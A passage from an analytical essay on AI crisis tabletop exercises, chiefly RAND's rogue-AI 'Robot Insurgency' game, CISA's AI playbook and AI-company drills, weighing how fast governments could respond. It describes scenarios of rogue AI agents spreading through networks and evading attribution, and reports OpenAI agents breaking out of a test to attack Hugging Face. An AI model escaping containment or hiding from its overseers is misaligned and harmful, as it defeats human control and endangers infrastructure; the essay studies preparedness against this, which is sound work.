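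No-regret actions can also do harm. The players recognised that emergency measures would have serious effects on the economy and daily life. Disconnecting a data centre, for example, might also disconnect a hospital. The players asked for estimates of these effects, but nobody could provide them, so the committee couldn't check that a measure would do more good than harm whoever the attacker was.

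### What the players lacked

The most concrete product of the four runs is a list of missing capabilities, and the table below gives the main ones. The last column shows which step of the response each capability would shorten. That column is an interpretation, because Smith and colleagues don't sort the capabilities this way.

| What players lacked | Sessions in which it came up | Step it would mainly shorten |
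|---|---|---|
| Rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks, including who owns an agent | All four | Verify and attribute |
| A way to shut down selected machines and infrastructure, jointly with the companies that build and run them | All four | Carry out |
| A way to attack a rogue AI agent | All four | Carry out |
| Backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care | All four | Carry out |
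| A back channel to Beijing about rogue AI | All four | Decide and carry out |
| Plans for informing and guiding the public | Two | Carry out |
| Communications that the AI could not have compromised | One | Carry out |

To address the attribution problem, the players wanted somebody to be able to examine an AI model quickly, judge how dangerous it was, trace its owner and work out whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. Some suggested capturing copies of the agent to study. The players weren't sure what kind of organisation could do this work. Most people with the right skills work for private companies, so the government might need a standing arrangement with the AI developers. It would also need information from the owners of the affected networks about what the agents were doing. If officials have to negotiate that access after an attack has begun, the negotiation becomes part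 of *A*.

Players in every session doubted that the United States could shut down dangerous machines on a large scale. To do so selectively, officials would need to know which machines were in use, which of them were vulnerable and whom to call at each company. Some of those companies would be abroad, since many of the robots might be imports. Some players wanted physical switches inside the machines, because a software switch might fail if the attacker already controlled the software. In two sessions that included backcasting, players worried that a government requirement to put shutdown switches in a wide range of products could harm security and civil rights.

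The players also asked what they should unplug first. They had no better list than the critical infrastructure sectors that the Department of Homeland Security defines, so they used that. Whole sectors are too broad to show which plants to disconnect, and the players said they needed more detail. This gap looks easier to close than the others because an inventory of vulnerable systems, with a contact for each, requires no new technology, although somebody has to compile it and keep it up to date.

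Players considered options ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They had no good way to judge which options would work. They also wanted rules of engagement, meaning guidance on when and how to use force, for an opponent that operates mostly in computer networks. Writing those rules in advance would leave less to debate when the decision has to be made.

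The players also wanted to arrange cooperation with China early. In all four sessions, they thought the second turn called for international cooperation, including with Beijing, and that a back channel should already exist so that both sides were familiar with the danger. The American government announced an AI incident channel with China in September 2026, well over a year after these sessions. The players separately asked for a playbook for starting wider international cooperation, because they thought setting it up during the crisis would take too long.

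The two groups that discussed the public could not settle what ordinary people should do. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines, as a form of civil defence. Others replied that people might wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Both groups agreed that the government needed effective messages, but a team writing the playbook would still have to decide whether civilians should destroy machines.

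The list includes almost nothing about how quickly the committee can meet, legal authority, or money. This is only weak evidence that these would cause few problems, because the session begins with the committee assembled and ends with a recommendation to the president. The players never face delays before or after the meeting.

### Who was in the room

Fifty people played Robot Insurgency, and 17 of them were current or former American officials. Eleven of those 17 were in the fourth session.

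| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The third session therefore consisted mostly of junior analysts imagining how Cabinet members would argue. Everyone in the fourth had worked in government. The current and former officials came from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies, and they included former deputy secretaries. RAND invited people who had worked on AI or national security, had taken an interest in AI, or were recommended by earlier invitees. A real Principals Committee would probably include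 more people who had never thought about rogue AI.

The demand for better attribution and a shutdown capability came up in all four sessions, including the one with no analysts. This is some evidence that it doesn't simply reflect what think tanks like to recommend. Smith and colleagues don't compare officials and analysts any further, so we don't know whether the officials reached a recommendation sooner, worried more about legal limits or preferred different actions.

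The four sessions trained few people who would handle a real crisis. The table combines current and former officials, so fewer than 17 were still in office. These were mostly mid-level and senior civil servants, along with political appointees and some military officers. They may well brief a Principals Committee one day, and could save it time if they already know what to ask for.

### Two Moonshots

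In Two Moonshots, the other scenario from 2025, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend 200 billion dollars on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold that it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support. The scenario involves no attack or deaths. RAND ran it six times, and lead author Joel Predd, Smith and colleagues published the results in October 2025.

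The players in Robot Insurgency disagreed about who had attacked them, while those in Two Moonshots disagreed about how much time they had. Their advice in Two Moonshots depended on how long they thought they had, which depended on what they thought AGI was. Some believed that the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage. For them, the warning window was at most a year long and might already be closing after the company's announcement. Players who expected the AGI threshold to matter less saw less reason to hurry.

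Players who saw a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which the report says would have meant "short-circuiting the U.S. government's traditional processes". This is the clearest evidence in the series that people in these roles will skip procedure to move faster. The exercises don't show how much time that would save, because a RAND player can skip the usual steps just by saying so, whereas Intelligence Rising may require a dice roll against Congress. In reality, an agency might refuse to spend money that Congress had not approved, and the shortcut could take longer than the normal route.

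Some of the procedures that players would skip also exist to catch mistakes, such as believing a false technical claim. The company that claims to have AGI wants government support, so it has a reason to exaggerate, and China's 12-month timetable includes a technical claim that may be wrong. Players in the six runs knew they had to judge whether such claims were true. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether reaching AGI first would give a durable advantage and what it would bring in the long run. A standing team of evaluators could save more time than an emergency order, because the committee would no longer have to choose between a slow check and no check at all.

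Players also disagreed about what a fast response should achieve. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow its progress or speed up America's. They often suggested capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some saw a chance to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead over China in return for an understanding with Beijing. Others weighed the risk that a push for advantage could destabilize the military relationship between the two countries.

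These aims conflict. Looser energy rules and more data are meant to speed up AI progress. If they work, the United States is better placed against China, but everybody has less time to find out whether the resulting systems are safe. A committee could act within a day on competition with China and, by doing so, make it harder to respond in time to unsafe AI.

Drawing on the six runs, Girven lists a need for credible technical verification, workable arrangements with AI companies, rapid threat analysis and the ability to act on short timescales. He says that even experienced policymakers struggled when they faced technical and geopolitical uncertainty together. He also writes that the exercises are beginning to reveal how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. That would be valuable, but it would require some way of scoring decisions and some variation in the scenario's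 pace. The Robot Insurgency report contains neither, and instead records what players discussed and wanted.

### Where the delay lies in other scenarios

Attribution was the obstacle in Robot Insurgency partly because the attack was impossible to miss. In Viral Uplift, a scenario about biological weapons, the players instead ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as their most important missing capability. The scenario begins when someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped create, causing a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. RAND held the exercise ten times with 119 participants, and Smith and colleagues published the results in April 2026, with Anton Shenk as lead author.

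Early warning lengthens the warning window by making the first usable sign available sooner. If a hospital network notices a new virus two weeks earlier, for example, the window is longer even if officials then take just as long to act. Faster attribution shortens the response time but leaves the window unchanged. An institution that could pay for only one of these improvements would need to know which kind of crisis it was more likely to face.

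The players in Viral Uplift also disagreed about whether AI only makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. As in Two Moonshots, their recommendations followed from these judgements. With a surveillance system, such a committee would learn of an outbreak sooner, but it would still have to decide what to do about the AI models.

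European officials faced a delay even before attribution. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France that used the same two-turn method. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model from a government-backed developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards and published its weights, the numerical values that allow anyone to run it.

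These players lost time arguing about whether they were in a crisis. Cyberattacks happen every day, and no one had agreed in advance how many, or how severe, would amount to a national emergency. Robot Insurgency avoids that argument by opening with 26 deaths and a meeting in progress. The argument would come up if an AI danger built up gradually, and the European officials concluded that governments should set thresholds for escalation beforehand. A threshold is easy to write down, but it could be hard to choose one that is neither met so often that it causes constant false alarms nor met too late.

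The officials also had to decide whether to act against a company their own government had promoted. Doing so would mean admitting a failure and damaging an asset the state had paid for. They had no independent way to measure the model's risks and relied on what the developer told them. Shamir and colleagues add that international negotiations were too slow for the crisis. No real negotiators took part, so this finding reflects the players' expectations, but the players were serving officials with some idea of how long such talks usually take.

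If governments depend this much on companies, having companies act first might avoid some of the delay. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time. Private firms do most of the advanced research, technology moves faster than regulation, and many of the effects appear in places the state doesn't directly control. They base their proposals on published literature, interviews with practitioners and observations from five RAND tabletop exercises.

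Some of their proposals would fill gaps that the Robot Insurgency players found. Even a small company that uses AI could keep an inventory of its AI systems, name an executive responsible for them and have a procedure for a person to override the system in important uses. Large developers and cloud providers could set up formal routes for escalating a problem. An official who wanted to isolate a group of machines could then call someone who knew which ones to switch off. Cibralic and colleagues consider these steps feasible under existing law and market conditions.

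Companies have a weak incentive to take this route because they bear the cost of an inventory, while much of the benefit goes to other people. The proposed remedy is for large customers, investors and insurers to make safety a condition of doing business. That might work for firms that depend on insurance or big contracts, but it would do little about a developer abroad that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download.

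### The reruns that would test the repairs

All these lists record what players thought would help. Smith and colleagues at RAND planned to run Robot Insurgency again with better-developed options, which could help show whether a particular change would make a committee act sooner. In some reruns, players might be able to analyse and attribute the attack quickly. In others, the scenario might assume that the country had already invested in protecting its infrastructure. Players might also receive ready-made playbooks and criticise them.

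Such a comparison could reveal a good deal even without real procedures. One set of groups could learn at the start that AI agents are responsible, while a similar set learns this only in the second turn. If the informed groups quickly agree to isolate certain data centres, the lack of attribution was causing the delay. If they argue for the first hour about which data centres to isolate and who can order it, the money would be better spent on inventories and legal preparation than on attribution. Giving players an attribution capability still wouldn't show whether anybody could build one, or how fast it would work against an agent that was trying to hide.

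Players who criticise a playbook at leisure can usefully find errors and missing steps, but this doesn't show whether the playbook saves time in a crisis. To test that, RAND would have to give it to some groups and withhold it from others, then present both with a crisis that doesn't quite match it. A playbook that helps only when the crisis matches it would be of limited use, given how uncertain RAND considers the form of an AGI crisis.

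RAND does not appear to have published any such reruns, or the synthesis across scenarios that both Smith and colleagues and Girven promised in October 2025, although the reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift alone cover 20 sessions. A synthesis could show which gaps recur whatever the crisis and so would be natural to repair first. Judging by these reports, a strong candidate is the lack of people inside government who can quickly check a claim about an AI system, whether from an intelligence agency or from the company that built it. To test speed, someone would also need to time the players from when they receive a briefing to when they agree on a recommendation.

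## Exercises run with governments and AI companies

RAND can recommend that the US government compile an inventory of vulnerable machines, but it can't order anyone to do so. An agency or company that runs its own exercise may have the staff, money and authority to fix what it finds. It also has reasons to keep the results private, since a list of its weaknesses would embarrass it and help attackers. Outsiders can't assess unpublished exercises, and the public record probably understates how many take place.

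### CISA's two tabletops and the playbook

The clearest public example of an AI exercise contributing to a fix comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American federal networks, power grids and water systems from hackers. In June 2024, federal officials, AI developers and cybersecurity companies met in Reston, Virginia, for a four-hour tabletop exercise. Axios's *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) described it as the first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. The players worked through how their organisations would share information and coordinate a response, and some told Axios that such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack.

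When CISA announced the exercise, it described the session as support for a playbook it was already developing. The players therefore didn't discover that a plan was missing, although they may have improved the one CISA was writing.

CISA then held a second tabletop to test a draft of its playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators that use AI. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, one aim of the exercises was to see how companies would handle an AI incident that unfolds in several stages. The agency published the first scenario so other organisations can run it. It released the finished playbook in January 2025, about seven months after the first session, and promised regular updates.

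Few AI exercises have led to a draft, a second test and a published document. The published document only asks companies that build or use AI to tell CISA about incidents and vulnerabilities, and explains what CISA may do with the information. Sharing is voluntary, so a company can wait a month to report without breaking any rule.

A playbook like this can help a company work out more quickly whom to tell and what to include, but it does less to speed up the decision whether to tell anyone. An opinion piece in CyberScoop says that after the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, many private companies worried that sharing details with federal agencies would expose their data or get them into trouble with regulators. The piece commends the playbook but argues that it will work only if companies trust the government, which requires legal protection, clear rules for handling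 shared information and secure channels for sending it. A four-hour tabletop is a poor test of that trust because players don't risk a lawsuit by disclosing a fictional breach.

### What happened to CISA afterwards

The playbook also depends on CISA having staff available to respond. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025. Its chief AI officer left in 2025, and CISA had not replaced her by May 2026. The playbook was supposed to make it easier for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with, but an industry source told Axios that the cuts had made this harder.

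It is unclear whether anyone has used the playbook in a real incident. In spring 2026, when officials worried that Anthropic's Mythos model would make cyberattacks much more powerful, a White House office led the early calls with technology companies. CISA's acting director took part, but one source told Axios that he had little influence, and the agency did not get initial access to the model. Axios doesn't mention the playbook. Officials were preparing for attacks rather than responding to one, so this doesn't mean the playbook failed, but CISA had a minor role in discussions where one would expect it to be central.

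CISA's decline may not be permanent. The acting director told staff that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people, and a draft executive order would have given it a part in coordinating repairs to vulnerable software. Some experts also doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure before the cuts. Still, someone has to stay responsible for a corrective action for as long as the danger lasts, and a document can't make up for the loss of so many CISA staff.

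*US cyber agency CISA had to build its incident playbook* (kamal, 2026), a brief item from July 2026, reports CISA's admission that it "missed" an opportunity by not writing a response plan before a security incident. The incident may have had nothing to do with AI, but practising with other organisations evidently hadn't given CISA a plan for every emergency of its own.

### The same question in 2026

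The American government took up AI incident reporting again on 4 October 2026, when President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the task force will review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and failures, and recommend ways to improve the government's response, including by using powers it already has. Its report is due within 120 days, or around 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

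Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that the group set up a committee on reporting and response mechanisms at its first meeting, and another on protecting critical infrastructure. In November, members discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI. They also considered how infrastructure companies could disclose attacks without fear of legal trouble, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, which says the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting.

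CISA's players had worked on information sharing almost two and a half years earlier. CISA's first exercise involved an attack on an AI-enabled system, while the task force was discussing attacks carried out with AI or by it. The obstacle to sharing is much the same in both cases, because a company has to decide whether telling the government is worth the risk. The playbook did not settle that question, and could hardly have done so, because CISA can't change the law on its own.

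The legal protection is uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share certain information about threats. Congress extended it in September 2026 with a stopgap that was due to expire in early December. If it lapses, a company's lawyers may want to spend longer on each disclosure, which would delay the first warning of an attack to other companies even if everyone has rehearsed the call.

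A reporting deadline would address the delay more directly. But it could also lead companies to file a thin report on time and withhold details investigators need, so the government would probably also need to offer companies legal protection. The task force could test this at little expense by giving company lawyers the same hypothetical breach under different rules and asking what they would disclose, and when.

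News reports of the task force's first weeks describe meetings, committees and a risk study, but no exercise. The task force may also find it hard to agree on what a good response is. Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead in AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026), and the players in RAND's Two Moonshots disagreed over how much weight to give that lead relative to safety.

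### Canada's scenario workshop

Canada's exercise looked much further ahead than CISA's. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

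Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), explain how the organisers built the scenarios. They started with three uncertainties: how fast AI improves by 2030, whether people can control it, and how many companies or states have the most advanced systems. With five possible rates of progress, two levels of control and three numbers of leading actors, there are 30 combinations. The workshop considered five:

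| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About as capable as in 2025, but easier to control | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced and mostly controllable, but short of AGI | People gradually lose their role in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War between AI powers |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
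| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction |

The organisers favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. They left out scenarios in which AI reaches AGI and advances no further, since they expect many fast copies of an AGI to produce superintelligence soon afterwards. If they are right, a government that waits for AGI before acting would have almost no time left before superintelligence.

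In one of the workshop's more demanding recommendations, participants proposed that nobody should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable, and that scientists should define capability thresholds above which a developer needs permission before building a system. Requiring permission in advance would mean the decision is made before a crisis, but officials would have to agree on the thresholds early, without an emergency to force an agreement.

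Participants in Ottawa examined possible futures and what to do about them. In FEMA's terms, the event was closer to a seminar or workshop than a tabletop exercise. It could introduce officials to dangers they had not considered, which is a reasonable first stage. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the findings preliminary and want more detailed planning to follow.

The report argues that even a five percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plans. That is a good argument for preparing, but it doesn't help an official choose what to prepare first. The summary of recommendations addresses governments in general and doesn't give a responsible department or a date for each recommendation, so it is hard to tell which Canadian office should have done what by now. The report wasn't published until 2026, at least nine months after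 the workshop, although it warns that AGI might be only one or two years away.

Canada also can't carry out the most important recommendations alone. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think avoiding the worst outcomes will probably require cooperation among all the governments with jurisdiction over the leading AI companies. In the meantime, they want other countries to prepare agreements that the United States and China could join later. The Chinese team in the AI Futures exercise had the same difficulty.

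### A simulated loss of control in Washington

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a crisis simulation on 8 April 2025, two weeks after the Ottawa workshop. It was held alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington that drew people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. Participants had to respond to the crisis as American bodies, such as the CIA and the State Department, or as foreign governments, including China's.

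The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise in which ambiguous intelligence suggests that a leading AI laboratory may have lost control of a system. Signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure then emerge, and China may have discovered AGI. As in Robot Insurgency, the players had to consider a foreign state and an out-of-control AI at once. They struggled with how to verify the intelligence and what response would be proportionate.

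One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and that it seemed impossible to write one that would cover them all. His second point is a serious objection to the usual call for playbooks, since a detailed plan for the wrong crisis could slow people down. But officials could still plan the actions that would be useful whichever crisis occurred, such as contacting the laboratory's management, getting an independent look at the system and finding out who has the power to shut it down.

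Huang's impression that a plan is missing has some support. In September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists gathered about 80 people, including two members of Congress, at the Capitol to discuss AGI. Its report, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), finds that the US government has yet to develop robust contingency plans for future AI systems that introduce systemic risks. It suggests more wargames and a coordination centre, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, that could bring intelligence and planning together. Both accounts come from organisations that want more work on AI risk and might not know about a classified plan.

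The Institute for Security and Technology planned to use what it learned in its next phase of research on loss of control and human oversight. That is a sensible use of a think tank's results, but others would have to fix the problems the exercise found. The institute also concluded that current ways of responding to crises may not be equipped for the speed of AI threats. This is a judgement based on the discussion rather than a measurement, because the institute's account doesn't include how long the players took to act.

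Anyone who writes a plan has to decide what triggers it, the question that held up the European officials in RAND's exercises. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as an event that could be expected to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars of damage. This is consistent with the most severe tier of China's national plan for natural disasters and with the definition of catastrophic risk in a Californian law on AI. Adopting a tier that officials already use would avoid some argument. But if they wait for the deaths or damage, they will respond too late to an AI agent that spreads quietly before it does harm, so they would need a second trigger based on what the agent can do or how far it has spread.

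### Drills at AI companies

In many AI emergencies, the developer will be the first to know and the only one able to switch the system off, so its drills may matter more than the government's.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that assesses AI companies, noted in its November 2025 *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* that Anthropic had promised "incident readiness exercises" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets out how the company manages risks from increasingly capable models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are comparable. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* describes how all three companies monitor models for dangerous capabilities. This monitoring should help them detect some dangers before they release a model, but it doesn't train anybody to respond once a model has escaped. The companies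 revise these documents often, and updated all three in 2025, so a drill promised in one version may be dropped from the next.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios in October 2026 that the company holds exercises in which teams work through different scenarios, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. AI companies' wider planning covers cases such as a swarm of AI agents escaping from an internal test or a criminal finding a new use for a public model. OpenAI's agents had already broken out of a test that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

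Much of this planning concerns politics. Executives are discussing how the public and Congress would react to a disaster, which many insiders expect within six to twelve months. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports that the planning focuses on educating Congress. The article also reports that Anthropic declined to comment and that one security executive called the fear of a swarm taking over the internet "far-fetched". The companies don't expect new regulation until after a disaster, but they want to influence it. Having a bill ready could make obtaining authority faster, though only for the next emergency, and companies that draft it will look after their own interests. One bipartisan proposal would require a kill switch in advanced AI systems. Experts doubt that shutting down every system would be practical, and RAND's players had similar doubts.

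It is also unclear who at OpenAI would act on an exercise's findings. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company broke up its Preparedness team days after disclosing the Hugging Face attack. The team had assessed the risks of OpenAI's models and developed ways to reduce them. OpenAI may have given this work to other teams, and the exercises apparently did not end with the team, since the spokesperson's statement came later. But a reorganisation can easily leave no one responsible for finishing a fix.

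AI companies could learn more from drills than CISA learned from its tabletops, because the companies control the systems being tested. A developer could release a harmless agent inside its own network without warning the engineers on duty, then time how long they take to notice it, trace it and cut off its access. After fixing whatever slowed them down, the developer could repeat the drill with a different agent and publish the response times from both drills.

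## What an exercise can and cannot measure about speed

Most AI exercises can't measure response time in real minutes or hours, because the designer controls the scenario's clock. A company can get that measurement by timing its engineers as they cut off a test agent.

### Time compression

Consider a 30-minute round that represents three months, roughly the pace of the AI Futures Project's exercise. Three months is about 2,190 hours, so the ratio of scenario time to playing time is

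*C* = 2,190 hours / 0.5 hours = 4,380

or about 4,400 to 1. Each minute at the table represents three days. If the White House players argue for ten minutes about whether to call an AI company's chief executive, a month of the scenario has passed.

Intelligence Rising compresses time even more, fitting six two-year rounds into four hours, a ratio of about 26,000 to 1. At that rate, the last two minutes of the round in which the American team failed to think of sending troops into Alphabet represent about five weeks. A real president would have had generals and lawyers suggesting options throughout those weeks. Compression can therefore make governments look slower to think of options than they are.

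It can also make them look faster to act. A team can propose a recruitment drive in one sentence, and if the facilitator accepts it, the new researchers are at work by the next round. These two errors push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger, so we can't convert game time into real time by multiplying by a constant.

The length of a round also limits how short a delay a game can measure. With two-year rounds, a government that responds after three weeks looks the same as one that responds after twenty months. Nor can such a game capture a warning window of a few days or weeks, which is plausible for an AI agent copying itself between networks.

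In RAND's Robot Insurgency, the committee talks at about the speed of a real meeting, and then the facilitator announces that a week has passed. Parson (1996), in *A Global Climate-Change Policy Exercise*, describes a much bigger jump, of fifteen years overnight. He ran a three-day test in Austria with 25 participants, divided into teams for the European Union, Russia, China and the United States. On Thursday they prepared for and negotiated at a climate conference set in 2005, and on Friday they did the same for one set in 2020.

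Parson's scenario for the first day also included almost ten years of stalled climate negotiations, a delay that no player had caused. Parson needed the problem to be unsolved and still politically important when play began. Because the delay was a premise of the exercise, it isn't evidence that governments take ten years to return to a neglected problem.

The week that investigators need in Robot Insurgency and the slow regulation in Intelligence Rising are premises of the same kind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues defend the second premise by noting that car regulation took about a century to bring deaths close to their lowest level, and that social media went unregulated for more than a decade. These examples are reasonable grounds for expecting governments to be late with AI, but playing the game 43 times doesn't add to that evidence.

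### Which steps each format tests

The table below compares three formats on the six steps of a response.

| Step | Two-turn meeting | Multi-round takeoff game | Functional exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | No: an expert briefs the players | Partly: players may look for hidden dangers | Partly: controllers send in reports, and staff have to recognise what they mean |
| Verify and attribute | No: the script supplies the answer | Partly: players can investigate, but dice or rulings often decide what they find | Partly: staff check simulated evidence |
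| Convene | No: everyone is already in the room | No: everyone is already at the table | Yes |
| Decide | Yes, with stand-ins for most officials | Yes, against rivals | Yes, if the real decision-makers take part |
| Obtain authority and money | No, though players may notice that they lack a power | No: the facilitator rules on it | Partly: lawyers can draft an order, but no legislature votes |
| Carry out | No | No: the facilitator rules on it | Partly: staff send real messages, but crews and equipment usually stay where they are |

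A discussion mainly tests the decision, and how well it does so depends on who is playing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, and were unsure whether players who seemed confident in a role portrayed it accurately.

People who have set aside an afternoon for a game can also concentrate on one crisis, while a real National Security Advisor will have several other problems to deal with that day. The facilitators found players more engaged in person than online, partly because email distracted them less.

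Obtaining authority and carrying out a decision are hard to include in an exercise because they involve so many people. Parson's exercise was part of a project on how countries implement environmental agreements, yet it left out how each country would carry out its commitments at home. He judged that including this would require many more roles and a detailed picture of each country's politics and institutions, which was beyond the project and perhaps not feasible at all. An AI tabletop with a dozen players has the same problem, since nobody plays the procurement officer who has to find backup pumps for a water plant or the engineer who has to install them.

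### A 43-day response and a 30-day window

A simple example shows why it matters which steps an exercise leaves out. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose an AI agent is spreading through computer networks, and after 30 days nobody will be able to remove it. It takes 10 days for anyone to recognise the first sign. Analysts need 7 days to verify what is happening, officials take 2 days to convene and decide, obtaining legal authority and money takes 14 days, and engineers need 10 days to carry out the decision. If each step waits for the one before, the response latency is

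*L* = 10 + 7 + 2 + 14 + 10 = 43 days

and the response comes 13 days too late.

| Change | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 days | 13 days late |
| Halve the time to convene and decide | 42 days | 12 days late |
| Start the legal work as soon as someone recognises the sign | 34 days | 4 days late |
| Grant the authority and money in advance | 29 days | 1 day to spare |

Halving the decision time saves only one day, and a committee that met and decided instantly would save only two. Starting the legal work on day 10 saves nine days because it overlaps with verification and the decision. This saving assumes that lawyers can work without knowing who or what is responsible.

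Granting authority in advance would save up to 14 days and is the only single change that could bring the total within the window, with at most one day to spare. Instant detection or instant execution would each save 10 days, leaving the response three days late. If officials needed two days to invoke their standing power, the total would be 31 days, again too late. If the agent spread twice as fast and the window shrank to 15 days, officials would have to shorten several steps at once.

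Giving an official advance authority to disconnect data centres immediately also creates a risk that the official will disconnect the wrong ones. A legislature could reduce this risk without delaying the action by making the power lapse after a few days unless a court confirmed its use.

A tabletop exercise on this crisis would cover at most the two days of convening and deciding, which is less than 5% of the total response time. The players might get better at deciding and rightly feel faster, but the response would still be far too late. However, if a player asked who has the power to disconnect a private data centre, they might find that nobody in the room knows. The exercise would then have revealed the 14-day problem without measuring it.

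### What a game is good evidence for

Wargamers disagree about what their games can establish. *Admitting What We Know*, by Banks, lists claims from the literature that range from providing insight to testing hypotheses. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2019) judges validity by whether knowledge from a game corresponds closely enough to the real environment to help solve problems there. By that standard, one session can be good evidence that a plan is missing but very poor evidence of how long the plan would take to write.

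This is partly because some findings are easier to check afterwards than others. If players think the government lacks a legal power, its lawyers can look up the law, so one session is enough to raise the question and it doesn't matter much that the scenario was fictional. But the only way to check players' claim that they could isolate a data centre in three hours is to try it or find a record of a similar case.

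Games are therefore most useful for finding missing information, missing plans, unclear authority and incompatible options. The argument about attribution and the doubts about shutting machines down in Robot Insurgency are examples. Players also wanted to understand the motives of an AI that didn't communicate, so they could try to talk to it.

In every session, at least some participants also wanted a playbook for rapidly developing AI to defend against the attack. That could conflict with isolating compromised data centres, since the defenders might need the same computers. A planner can investigate this conflict now without knowing whether a real committee would take two hours or two days to notice it.

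Players may also think a plan is missing when they have never seen it. Somebody should check whether one exists before paying for another, but an existing plan won't save time if the people who would have to use it don't know about it.

Smith and colleagues think games suit problems whose important factors nobody fully understands yet, and they cite a 1996 book chapter by Parson, who designed the climate exercise. A blog post summarising the chapter, *Parson* (2007), shows that he was much more sceptical about other uses. He thought complex games unsuitable for most experiments because researchers can't easily repeat them under controlled conditions. Simple games about general questions, such as basic negotiation exercises, have less of this problem. The goals of his own climate exercise "explicitly excluded" predicting the future and testing hypotheses about crisis decision-making.

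Repeating a complex game many times doesn't remove the difficulty of interpreting its results about speed. The Intelligence Rising facilitators ruled somewhat differently on matters such as nationalising a company or judging whether an advanced AI was safe. If American teams took control of companies sooner in one facilitator's games than in another's, the rulings could explain the difference. The facilitators also regularly exchanged lessons, so their impressions were not independent.

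One argument for games is that there are no records of an AI takeoff to study instead. People who have imagined a shock may also recognise it sooner. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention the oil company Shell, whose scenario planning is famous for helping it cope with the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors. But this is a single case, well known because the company did well, and scenario planning need not involve a game. It makes the benefit plausible but doesn't show how many days an AI exercise would save.

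Parson also doubted that games could teach decision-makers the essentials of a complex problem. The designers would need insights that were true, lasting, and more important in practice than whatever the participants understood better than the designers did. He saw more value in games that prompt new ideas, provided that players can challenge the design itself in a critical debriefing afterward.

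A debriefing of that kind could also improve a tabletop's treatment of time. The facilitator could ask each official how long a step took in the last real emergency, and what the shortest and longest plausible times would be. Analysts could compare the answers with the agency's records. The estimates would probably be optimistic, but they would be better than a scenario writer's assumption that a step takes a week. Analysts could also use them to decide which step to time first.

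### An exercise that would measure time

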